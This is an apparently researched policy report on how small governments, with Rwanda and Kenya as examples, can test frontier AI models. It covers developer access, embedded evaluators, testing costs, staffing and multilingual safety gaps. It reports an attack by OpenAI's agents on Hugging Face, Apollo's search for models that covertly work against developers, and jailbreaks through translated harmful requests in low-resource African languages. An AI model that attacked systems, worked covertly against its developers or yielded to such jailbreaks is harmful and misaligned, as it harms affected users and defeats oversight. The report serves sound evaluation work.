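Governments first got early access to models by asking developers for it. Haven (2024), in *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*, described what came of a pledge that leading developers made to the British institute in 2023. By June 2024 Anthropic and Google DeepMind had followed through, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had let the institute test anything before launch. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to share models with the American institute before and after release. The British institute also passed test results to its American counterpart that summer. Haven asked what would happen if the testers found a serious problem, a question that a voluntary agreement does not settle.

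Non-governmental evaluators depend on similar goodwill. METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, takes no payment for its risk assessments but accepts model access and usage credits from developers. For its first Frontier Risk Report, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test internal models and read their reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then had a say over the non-public evidence.

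Most researchers elsewhere get at most credits, which pay for queries to the ordinary commercial interface but give no deeper access to the models. Adan and colleagues recorded that Uhura, a safety benchmark from the African research community Masakhane, tested OpenAI and Anthropic models with free credits from OpenAI. IrokoBench, another African benchmark, relied on five short-term sources of credits, each with its own application. None of the African benchmarking projects in their sample documented access to unreleased versions or to the internals of commercial models, so the evidence arrived after the developers had decided to release the models.

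The EU can compel access to general-purpose models, because the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents from a developer. If these do not settle whether the developer complies, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then provide access through an interface or other technical means, including source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

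These powers are new, and much depends on how the Commission interprets them. The Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it, and Charnock and colleagues devised their access levels partly to fill that gap. The Commission's AI Office has some practice, having run tests in a joint exercise with other institutes in July 2025, and METR gives it technical assistance. But a cooperative exercise is a poor guide to how much access a company will give under threat of a fine.

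Rwanda could copy the relevant articles of the AI Act into its own law, but its market is too small to give them much force. It also cannot rely on waiting for the European findings, because the Act obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets, which may keep it from sharing the most useful details.

A country with a small market, acting alone, can more plausibly demand things that the developer can easily provide. It could ask for the non-confidential part of the documents the developer has already prepared for the EU. As a customer, it could use its contracts to require a query limit high enough for proper testing, notice before the developer changes the model behind a public service, and the logs of any agent that works on government systems. It could also insist on the right to publish what its testers find. None of this would reveal a model's internals, but it would improve the tests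 a health ministry most needs.

### Testing without the developer's blessing

Anyone with an account can start testing, but safety tests often look like abuse. A tester who tries a thousand ways of getting a model to explain how to poison someone may break the same terms of service as a person who plans to do it. The developer can close the account or, in principle, sue. Adan and colleagues cited earlier research on both risks, which has led to calls for a "safe harbour" for evaluators.

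The idea of protecting evaluators comes from computer security, where companies commonly promise not to take legal action against researchers who look for flaws in good faith and report them responsibly. Some companies also pay for the reports. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024) describes an October 2024 workshop where many speakers agreed that AI evaluators need similar protections, both legal (a promise not to sue) and technical (a promise not to suspend accounts for legitimate testing). One speaker, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind, had worked on attacks that extract personal information from a model's training data or steal parts of a commercial model. Such work is valuable because criminals could carry out the same attacks, but without an agreement it is hard to tell apart from theft.

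A safe harbour protects testers but doesn't oblige anyone to give them access, so it is most useful to researchers who already have accounts. A company's promise also binds only that company. A university team in Nairobi might have OpenAI's permission and still break a broadly written Kenyan law on computer misuse, which only Kenya can amend. A national institute is probably less worried about a lawsuit than about losing its account halfway through a test. A government that buys AI services can ask for a contract clause against that.

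### Models that outsiders cannot query

Until 2026, governments outside the access agreements could usually test a new frontier model on the day it went on sale. This was too late to influence the release, but they could see what their citizens would be using. Restricted releases have removed part of this access. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview, and OpenAI kept the full cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra for a small group of testers while selling a version that refuses advanced cyber requests.

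There is a good case for these restrictions, since a model that finds software flaws quickly is dangerous in the wrong hands. But a tester in Nairobi who has only the public version of Astra can usefully test how firmly it refuses, not measure what the unrestricted version could do to Kenya's payment systems if somebody stole or misused it. Her government has to rely on whatever the developer and the testers with fuller access publish.

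The restrictions may also widen the gap in defence, because organisations with access can look for flaws in their own systems before attackers get similar tools, while others have to wait. A small government might therefore do better to ask for help with defence, such as a scan of its critical systems by someone with access, than for permission to evaluate the model itself. The developer could agree to such help without giving the government access to the model.

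### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The promises followed a July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit had spent only six days on OpenAI's premises investigating the attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

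Anthropic moved first. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that in October the company gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly comparable to that of its own risk staff. METR can publish without prior approval, subject to redactions in areas such as customer data and details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* added that METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified. Only METR has these terms, and evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish.

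OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is more limited. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access", and OpenAI chose four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce agreed to spend six weeks on site reviewing the company's internal alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend, and expects to report to both the company and the public. Goodfire will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers but will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work.

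Apollo has published the most detail about its terms. Its team of six will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If an employee tells the team something important, Apollo cannot publish it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

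The companies choose the evaluators under both programmes. Mother Jones reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual team members and decides which staff they may speak to. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that no standards for such work exist yet. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company had already set out its own expectations in September, including time to fix problems before publication.

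Informal conversations with employees help outside evaluators because employees know where to look. In the autumn OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them told CNBC (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026) that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak. A safe harbour for outside testers would not protect employees.

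The programmes are still useful to a government without a frontier laboratory. They cover unreleased models and internal use, which no national institute could examine from outside, and the dangers they test for vary little from one country to another. But such a government will see only the public reports, has no say in the questions evaluators study, and cannot inspect the evidence that a company has removed from those reports. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that governments and industry set standards for evaluators and ensure that they have funding and access. Even then, each developer would hire its own evaluator, so a small state would gain most from a rule that the full report also goes to governments that use the product.

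### Open-weight models as a substitute

A government that cannot examine the internals of a closed model can download an open-weight one and do almost everything in the table above. It can inspect the model's internal workings, train it further and repeat a test next year on the same version. It needs nobody's permission, and no company can withdraw the model once the government has a copy. However, the government usually still cannot get the training data or the developer's internal records.

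If a ministry plans to run an open-weight model in its own clinics, these tests are direct evidence about the system it will use. They are also direct evidence about misuse, since a criminal can download the same model and remove its safeguards with a little more training. Testers should therefore try to remove the safeguards themselves instead of counting how often the original model refuses.

Using an open-weight model to learn about a closed one is harder. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, by months rather than years according to recent estimates. If the lag on some task is six months, a test of the best downloadable model shows roughly what the closed models could do half a year ago. That is a reasonable lower bound on what they can do now, but a government worried about a new danger wants an upper bound, which the test doesn't provide. The lag also differs between kinds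 of task, so a lag measured on cyber tasks is no guide to the lag in biology or medical advice.

The ease of jailbreaking a downloaded model reveals very little about the safeguards of a closed service, which surrounds its model with filters and account monitoring that the developer can update overnight. One model's behaviour is also hard to infer from another's. Two models with equal scores in mathematics may differ in how often they deceive a user or give dangerous advice in Kiswahili, because their developers trained them on different data.

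The lag is more useful for predicting what downloadable models will be able to do. If British testers report that a closed model can now break into a certain type of system, a government with the same type of system can expect a downloadable model to do the same some months later. It could spend those months on repairs without access to the closed model. When the downloadable model arrives, the government can check the forecast itself if it has the hardware to run the model and people who know how to test it.

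## Compute, money and staff

Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (April 2026) listed a science benchmark that cost 19 cents to run on the cheapest AI agent and $77 on the most expensive. In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reported that one model's attempts at 68 mathematics problems cost more than $220,000 in computing. Most of this variation in cost comes from the choice of model, the length of the tasks and the number of repeats, so a government that understands these factors can control much of the cost.

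### The parts of the bill

The cost of testing r releases of a model with the same set of tasks is roughly

B + H + r × [n × k × (c + s) + E]

Building the tasks costs B, and measuring how well people do on them costs H. Testers pay both once, at least until the tasks need replacing. For each release, they run n tasks k times each, paying c dollars for model use and s dollars for scoring per attempt, plus E for experts to review the results. Model use alone costs n × k × c.

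Most of the cost of building a hard test is paying experts. Epoch AI says its main cost for a set of unsolved problems is paying mathematicians, because each problem needs its own program to check proposed answers. Security tests may also need expensive materials. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that he would have to buy unpublished software flaws to build a harder version of one cybersecurity benchmark. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the Russian and North Korean governments bid in the same market.

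A score of 40% is hard to interpret without knowing what a competent person would score. Good Ventures' *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* (2025) records a grant of $70,000, partly for a tournament in which mathematicians would attempt some FrontierMath problems. METR's RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, used 71 attempts by human experts. At up to eight hours each, these took as much as 568 hours of scarce expert time. A health ministry testing a chatbot could get a human comparison more cheaply by paying local nurses to answer the same questions.

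The cost of running a benchmark depends heavily on the model being tested. *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act on behalf of patients, has 47 tasks with three attempts at each. The 141 attempts cost about $200 for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, at an estimated $1.44 each. *BixBench3* (2026) found that the average cost of a computational biology task ranged from $0.35 to $129.14 across models, and that the most expensive model did not get the best score. At those rates, one pass through the benchmark's 20 tasks costs between $7 and almost $2,600.

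Scoring is nearly free if a computer can check the answer. Otherwise testers often use a second AI model as a judge, which can cost more than the test itself. In OpenAI's PaperBench, an agent tries to replicate 20 research papers. Hugging Face priced one model's attempts at about $400 per paper. Grading adds $66 per paper with a cheap judge and about $830 with a stronger one. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, requires 1,875 conversations per model, each lasting four or five minutes. Testers pay for a simulated caller and an AI judge as well as the assistant, and a government testing a telephone helpline would have similar costs.

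Some AI answers need human experts to grade them. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, 30 referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three per submission. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, point out that the organisers must repeat this effort for every new system. Medical advice in Kinyarwanda would probably need the same kind of review, at least until someone shows that an AI judge agrees with Rwandan doctors.

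Repetition multiplies most of these costs. Hugging Face reports that performance on one customer-service benchmark can fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when an agent must succeed in all eight runs. The second figure is more relevant to a clinic, but measuring it takes eight times as many runs. Running nine models once on nine benchmarks for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, cost about $40,000. Running each model eight times on each benchmark would cost about $320,000.

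Testers can save money by using fewer tasks. Researchers cut one question-and-answer benchmark from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Agent benchmarks shrink much less, by a factor of 2 to 3.5 at best. *EarlyEval* (2026) instead stops an agent's run once its outcome is predictable. These methods are designed to preserve average scores or rankings, so they help little in finding rare failures.

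### A worked example

FrontierMath Erdős, the test behind Epoch AI's $220,000, is a convenient example because most of its costs are public, although few small governments need to know how a model does on unsolved mathematics. It consists of 68 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. A model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step, so scoring costs almost nothing. Each model got one attempt per problem, with a spending cap of $300. The most it could spend under these rules was therefore

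68 × 1 × $300 = $20,400

or $102,000 for the five models that Epoch tested. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved anything within the cap, with two proofs, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

Astra's run probably cost more than the cap implies. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so Epoch metered its spending at a cheaper model's prices. Astra's actual prices were about twice as high, and Adamczewski and Bloom calculated that at those prices the attempts that hit the limit had used $545 to $572 each. If 65 attempts hit the limit and the other three produced the proofs that cost $218, $247 and $405, the run used about $37,000 of computing at list prices. Epoch disallowed the $405 proof because it exceeded the cap. Any government that tests a model before its launch may have the same difficulty setting a budget.

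Epoch also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, more than ten times the protocol's ceiling, and raised the number of problems solved from two to five. Astra solved two of the five in only one of three attempts. If its true chance on such a problem is one in three, a single-attempt test will miss the ability two times out of three.

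Spending caps matter more when the task is dangerous. A patient attacker does not have to stop at $300, so a low score under a tight cap can't establish what they could achieve. One of Astra's proofs cost $1,384. A government that receives a reassuring result from another country's testers should check the spending cap and the number of attempts before relying on it.

The $20,400 also excludes the cost of building the test, which was relatively low because Google DeepMind's open library already contained Lean statements for 50 of the 68 problems. Epoch used AI to write the other 18, and Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who chose the problems, checked them. By 29 October 2026, mathematicians or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to the benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Later models may have seen those solutions in training, so testers will have to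 compare those models on the remaining problems.

### Rising and falling prices

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the cost of running three benchmarks on the best model available at the time rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. If that continued, a $20,000 run would cost between $60,000 and $360,000 a year later. The estimate is rough because it is based on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark.

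Over the same period, the cost of reaching a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. Both trends are possible because better models are often larger and reason at greater length. If the price of a unit of computing falls tenfold but a slightly better score requires a hundred times as many units, the total cost rises tenfold.

A ministry checking whether a model is good enough for its clinics benefits from the falling price of AI capabilities, because it can choose a cheap model that meets its standard and test that. A government that wants to know what the newest models make possible has to pay the rising price of evaluating them or rely on somebody who does. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* (Cottier, 2025) puts the cost of testing AI capabilities thoroughly at millions of dollars a year, yet the same capabilities soon become cheap enough for many users.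 A government that waits until it can afford such tests may therefore learn about a capability only after criminals can afford to use it.

The cost of testing AI agents varies enormously, and the prices published in 2026 include a good deal of waste. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%, according to Hugging Face. *ScrapeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents obey the law when they collect data from websites, spent $7,815.90 on six models and advises anyone building a similar test to start with cheaper ones. A small government can use cheaper models while it corrects its questions, then pay for the expensive models once the test works.

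### What institutes have to spend

Britain's institute has the largest budget among those with official figures cited here. DSIT, the British science and technology ministry, allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and planned then £60 million a year until 2029/30. The government announced a further £120 million in October 2026 (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), or $161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Spread evenly over four years, the increase would raise the annual budget by half. Computer Weekly reported that the institute will also move from DSIT to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

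According to Mint's opinion column *AI oversight*, the American institute gets $10 million a year, about a ninth of the British figure for 2025/26. The column might have left out money that reaches the institute by other routes. Comparisons are also difficult where testing is only part of an organisation's work. The EU put its AI Safety Unit inside the AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act, so the Office's total budget and headcount would overstate its testing capacity.

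Hugging Face argued that safety institutes testing frontier agents now run out of money before they run out of technical ability. The published prices don't support this for the larger institutes, but the argument is much stronger for small ones. Eight runs of the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard would take nearly a third of a $1 million annual budget, about 3% of a $10 million budget, and less than half a percent of the British institute's. Frontier testing can cost much more than standard benchmarks, however. The British institute, for example, has run agents for millions of steps to study what extra computing adds.

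Free model use from developers can stretch a government's budget, and even rich governments accept it. Britain's planned AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from the institute, will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab's job is to detect biological threats, so it will not be testing the companies that supply it. An evaluator that got two-thirds of its resources from the companies it tested would be in a much weaker position.

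AI safety evaluation has little independent funding. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish about their models. Developers did 68% of the evaluations internally. Funding for the rest came largely from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and some outside evaluators received money from developers whose models they helped to test.

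### When the location of computers matters

The United States has 75% of the computing power of the world's 500 largest known AI supercomputers and China has 15%, according to estimates cited by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. All other countries share the remaining 10%. Their small share is a serious obstacle to training a frontier model, which Hugging Face priced at $50 million to $100 million.

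Owning hardware matters much less for testing a model through a commercial interface. The tester sends text, the developer's computers run the model, and the price of each query includes the hardware. A team in Kigali can do this with laptops, a reliable connection and a budget for queries. However, the team doesn't control its access, because the developer can raise the price or close the account.

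Testers who download an open-weight model have to supply their own hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes of memory before it processes any questions. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least 13 chips, and in practice probably 16. At the price Hugging Face assumes, $2.50 per chip-hour, 16 chips cost $40 an hour, or about $29,000 for a month of continuous use. Further training would require more memory. Smaller models may fit on one chip.

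Most small governments should rent chips for the weeks when they need them. Buying is reasonable if the chips will be in constant use, or if the tests involve patient records that are not allowed to leave the country. Renting abroad leaves a government dependent on the cloud company.

Tests of AI research skills require chips even when the model being tested runs elsewhere, because the agent has to train other models as part of the task. The amount of compute can be modest. One pass through RE-Bench takes between 56 and 336 H100-hours, which costs $140 to $840 at $2.50 per H100-hour.

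### Why staff may be the tighter limit

A team with enough credits and chips can still produce a worthless score. Hugging Face reports that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in the original version of an airline customer-service benchmark. On two other benchmarks, faults in the test environment occurred in about 40% of runs. An official who ran the software and copied down the score would have missed both problems. Catching them requires staff who read the logs and know what a plausible result looks like.

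Such people are hard to hire and keep because frontier companies pay substantially more. Several institutes have reported this problem, according to Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. Some have tried joint university appointments, fellowships, and sabbaticals for people from industry. The first two suit a small country well, since a university lecturer can work for the government two days a week without giving up an academic career. A tester on leave from OpenAI would bring valuable experience but should probably not assess OpenAI's models.

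Security clearance requirements can further reduce the number of people a government can hire. Staff who handle an unreleased model or the details of an unrepaired flaw may need clearance, and vetting takes time and may exclude foreigners. These requirements would hurt a country with only a dozen qualified specialists, half of them working abroad, more than they hurt Britain. Such a country could reduce the problem by working mostly on public models and requiring clearance only for the person who receives confidential findings.

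India's slow start also suggests that money isn't the only obstacle. The country has plenty of engineers, yet its institute was still looking for a director 16 months after the government announced it. Rudra Chaudhuri, in the Hindustan Times, wanted a leader as able as the scientists who shaped India's atomic and space programmes. The delay may have had administrative causes as well.

AI can do some of the work. Epoch saved specialist labour by using AI to write 18 Lean statements, but it still needed Bloom to confirm that each statement matched the meaning of the original problem. Similarly, an AI model could draft a Kinyarwanda translation of a medical test overnight, but a nurse who speaks the language would have to check the questions.

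Running costs are higher relative to salaries in poor countries, because salaries are lower there but developers generally charge much the same dollar price for queries everywhere. Suppose a team tests 12 releases a year at about $1,300 each, the average cost per model in *ScrapeBench*, and makes two runs the size of the Erdős test. It would spend about $56,000 on model use. That is probably less than the cost of one experienced machine-learning engineer in London, but it might pay for several in Kigali. Staff are therefore likely to be the tighter limit in rich countries, while poor countries are short of both specialists and money.

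### The smallest useful team

A government that leaves frontier testing to others still needs people who can read foreign results, repeat some of the tests and adapt them. Five people could probably do this, with help from part-time experts.

| Post | Main work |
|---|---|
| Two evaluators | Judge the methods and statistics of foreign reports; design local tests |
| One software engineer | Run test software, reproduce published scores, read the logs |
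| One coordinator | Organise translators, nurses, teachers and other local experts |
| One official | Turn results into contract terms, warnings and decisions not to buy |

The team has two evaluators because a team with one would lose most of its judgement if that person took a job in London. Both need to be able to find details that a summary leaves out and decide whether those details matter for the government's question. In the Erdős run, for instance, the model could check how much of its budget was left, but the display used the wrong prices and showed about $140 still available when the model had actually spent $300. Adamczewski and Bloom disclosed this in a footnote and noted that the model might have paced its work differently with correct information.

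The engineer should begin by reproducing a published score using the same model version, questions and settings. If the result is very different, the local set-up is probably wrong, or the published description is incomplete. The team should change the language or add local tasks only after it has reproduced the score, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a lower score comes from the model or from a mistake in the set-up.

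The coordinator needs a budget to pay local experts by the hour. Some African projects have relied on short-term credits, which make it hard to repeat a test when the next model is released. A standing team should have enough money for at least one unplanned round of testing a year, because developers release models without regard to a ministry's budget cycle.

This team could not test whether a model helps with biological weapons, and it should not try. It would also struggle to investigate an incident like the one at the Medicare portal without help from a security agency. Neighbouring states could share the engineer and perhaps the evaluators through a regional centre. Each state would still need its own official, who has to work for the government that makes the decision, and its own coordinator, who needs to know which nurses to call.

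## Why results from elsewhere may not hold locally

A test result supports a claim only about conditions like those in the test. External validity is the extent to which the result holds under other conditions. A British finding that a model gives safe medical advice may not hold in Rwanda because people there ask in Kinyarwanda, because Rwandan fraudsters use different tricks, or because the clinic has no doctor to catch the model's mistakes. Adan and colleagues call this fit with local conditions contextual validity and separate it from a test's rigour and scale, so a large and careful test can still have low contextual validity.

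### Safeguards in other languages

*Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) defines a language as low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web text. According to *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI*, developers' safety work in such languages tends to come late and to rely on translated data and few human raters.

Early models were much easier to attack in low-resource languages. In 2023 Yong and colleagues translated harmful requests into such languages and succeeded in attacking GPT-4 79% of the time, according to *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025). *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) gives the rate for high-resource languages as below 15%. GPT-4 also had more trouble following instructions in low-resource languages. *The Language Barrier* (2024) found that it gave a relevant answer in only about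 80% of cases, compared with almost 100% in high-resource languages. These figures are for an older model, but Peppin, Kreutzer and colleagues (2025), in *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, still found a large gap for many languages outside a small, globally dominant group. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the field's neglect of other languages was growing.

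More recent models do better, though unevenly. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested models in Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Oromo, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Wolof, Yorùbá and isiZulu, with about 1,000 test prompts per language. An AI model wrote scenarios set in particular countries, with two harmless and two harmful requests for each. Native speakers checked the scenarios, labelled the requests and corrected machine translations of them. Each request exists in English and in the African language, so a difference in score should come from the language and not the subject. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then judged 2,500 responses per model. The table gives some of its scores out of 100.

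| Model | Safety, English | Safety, African languages | Language quality, English | Language quality, African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.8 | 96.7 | 99.0 | 86.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 87.8 | 82.7 | 93.3 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 87.5 | 68.5 | 73.5 | 46.8 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 9B | 77.4 | 55.1 | 73.8 | 46.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.0 | 32.2 | 74.1 | 8.4 |

The safety gap is about 2 points for Luna and 44 for Llama 3.1 8B. The top two models are closed and commercial, and the other three are open-weight. A ministry that downloads a small model to save money or keep patient records in the country may therefore face the largest loss. AfriqueQwen, which is adapted to African languages, did much better than the similarly sized Llama but still lost 22 points.

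The judge and the best-scoring model both come from OpenAI, and a judge may favour answers that resemble its own. Azime and colleagues had people check a sample of the judgements, which reduces this risk but does not remove it. An average score can also hide poor results in one language. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026), an audit of about 20 safety datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French, found that broad claims of multilingual coverage routinely failed to hold for individual languages. AfriGuard's ten languages do not include Kinyarwanda. Swahili and Shona are related to it, but a good score in Swahili is only weak evidence about Kinyarwanda.

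The columns on language quality matter because poor language ability can look like safety. If a model answers a request for poison with a garbled paragraph, it hasn't helped, and a simple count may record the answer as a refusal. Azime and colleagues call this "incidental non-assistance" and found it frequently. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports a similar finding from tests of six models on 400 prompts, each in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Where comprehension was low, apparent safety largely reflected a failure to engage with the request. Such a model could become more dangerous when its Yoruba improves, so testers need to score comprehension separately from refusal.

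Safety filters can block harmless requests too. Azime and colleagues also tested the separate filters that screen requests, and nearly half scored 53% or less on F1, a measure that falls with both missed harm and false alarms. Llama Guard and WildGuard mostly missed harm in African languages, while the others were more likely to flag harmless requests. A filter that makes the second kind of error might block a nurse's question about contraception.

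Some of the alarming figures rest on very little data. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35–55% in West African languages. The test had 14 prompts. If each prompt ran once, a refusal rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ±26 percentage points. The drop is large enough to justify a bigger test, but this one is too small to rank the languages.

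These gaps can close. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) found that a model's internal activity distinguishes harmful from harmless requests in lower-resource languages, but that this signal does not reliably lead to a refusal. When Azime and colleagues trained a small model, Tiny Aya Earth, on their examples, its F1 score for telling safe from unsafe requests in African languages rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. A government should therefore check the date and model version of a bad result as carefully as it would for a good one.

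### What a translated benchmark misses

The cheapest way to test a model in Kinyarwanda is to translate an English benchmark, but a translated question about American health insurance is still about American health insurance. MultiJail, an early safety test in ten languages including Swahili, had this weakness, according to Azime and colleagues. Translators also tend to write tidy sentences, while many people mix languages as they type. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) gives Hindi-English and Arabic-English as examples, and notes that developers validate safeguards on benchmarks that rarely resemble this mixed writing. Some newer material does, including the 4,216 attacks in GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*.

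A bad translation can make a good model look incompetent. Liz Orembo of the think tank Research ICT Africa, Orembo (2026), in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, cites machine translations that turned antibiotics into insecticides. Suppose this happens in a test question about how a patient should take her medicine. The model replies that nobody should swallow insecticide, which is excellent advice, and the scoring program marks it wrong because the answer key gives a dose. If a model would get a share p of correctly translated questions right, and a share t of the translations are so bad that it always loses the mark, its measured score is

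p × (1 − t)

With p at 90% and t at 10%, the score is 81%. Someone comparing this with an English score of 90% would report a nine-point gap in the model's ability, even though the translator caused all of it. The gap is larger than the safety gap for Gemini 3.6 Flash in the table above.

Translation errors can also make a model look safer than it is. If a harmful request loses its meaning in translation, the model has nothing harmful to answer and appears safe. Translating the answer key, or the model's reply for an English-speaking judge, can introduce more mistakes.

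Testers can catch many of these errors by giving the translated questions to local nurses before testing the model. If experienced nurses get a question wrong or find it baffling, the question is probably at fault. A better method is to have nurses write the questions in Kinyarwanda and then translate them into English for comparison. A translation error would then spoil the comparison but not the Kinyarwanda result the ministry needs.

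### Local patterns of misuse

Even someone who speaks the language perfectly may miss a threat that depends on local customs. Suppose somebody asks a model to write a polite text message asking a stranger to return money sent by mistake. In a country where people pay each other by phone, this may be the script of a common fraud. A safeguard test built around fake bank emails would not include this request, and a tester in London might label it harmless.

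Adan and colleagues describe how, in 2025, Kenyan researchers wrote their own tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for an international test of AI agents. Judging what counts as harm also takes local knowledge. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* reports that cultural stereotyping was the content most likely to get past the safeguards in Nigerian Pidgin. A foreign tester would struggle to tell affectionate jokes about an ethnic group from those that might start a fight.

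A model's general abilities still carry over from one country to another. If a foreign test shows that a model can write persuasive messages and adapt them to each victim, Kenya should assume the model can do the same there, at least in English. Local testing should focus on which harmful requests the safeguards fail to detect.

### Model risks and deployment risks

Orembo's article is mainly about the institutions around a model. She wrote it in July 2026, after the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where the discussion of safety focused on making national rules compatible. In her view this assumed that countries already agreed on what safety means. She distinguishes model risks, which arise from what a system can do, from deployment risks, which arise when an institution uses it on people. AI safety institutes mostly test for model risks such as help with weapons, cyberattacks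 and deception. Her examples of deployment risk are different:

- credit scoring that quietly shuts informal workers out of loans
- a digital identity scheme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse
- an automated welfare system with no avenue for appeal
- a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested

A model can pass every frontier safety test and still cause these harms, because the harm depends on who uses it and what happens when it is wrong. Safety rules often assume working courts, data protection authorities, reliable electricity and an active press. A transparency report can lead to a lawsuit or a newspaper story in a country that has them, but Orembo argues that the same report may change nothing where those institutions are weak.

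The same error rate in a welfare system can do more harm in one country than in another, depending on whether families can appeal quickly. If a system wrongly rejects 2% of 500,000 claims, it rejects 10,000 families. In a country with quick appeals, most of them lose some time, while in a country without them, they lose the money. A test of the model would produce the same 2% in both countries and miss this difference.

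Such harms are also hard to measure. In credit scoring, for example, a lender that turns down informal workers never learns which of them would have repaid, so it cannot find its mistakes in its own records. A Kenyan regulator could ask the lender to approve a small random sample of rejected applicants and track who repays, but nobody in London or San Francisco can run that test for Kenya.

Her category is very broad, however. A compulsory identity scheme might work exactly as designed and still be unjust. The remedy is a better law, and machine-learning engineers have no special skill in writing one. A safety institute that took responsibility for every bad use of a computer would probably handle most of them badly.

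A pandemic or a cyberattack would reach Africa too, where defences are often weaker. Even defensive progress can leave poorer countries behind. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that Mozilla used advanced AI models to help fix 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. People who install the update are safer, but a district hospital that cannot update its computers is arguably worse off, because attackers can study each fix to find the flaw it repaired.

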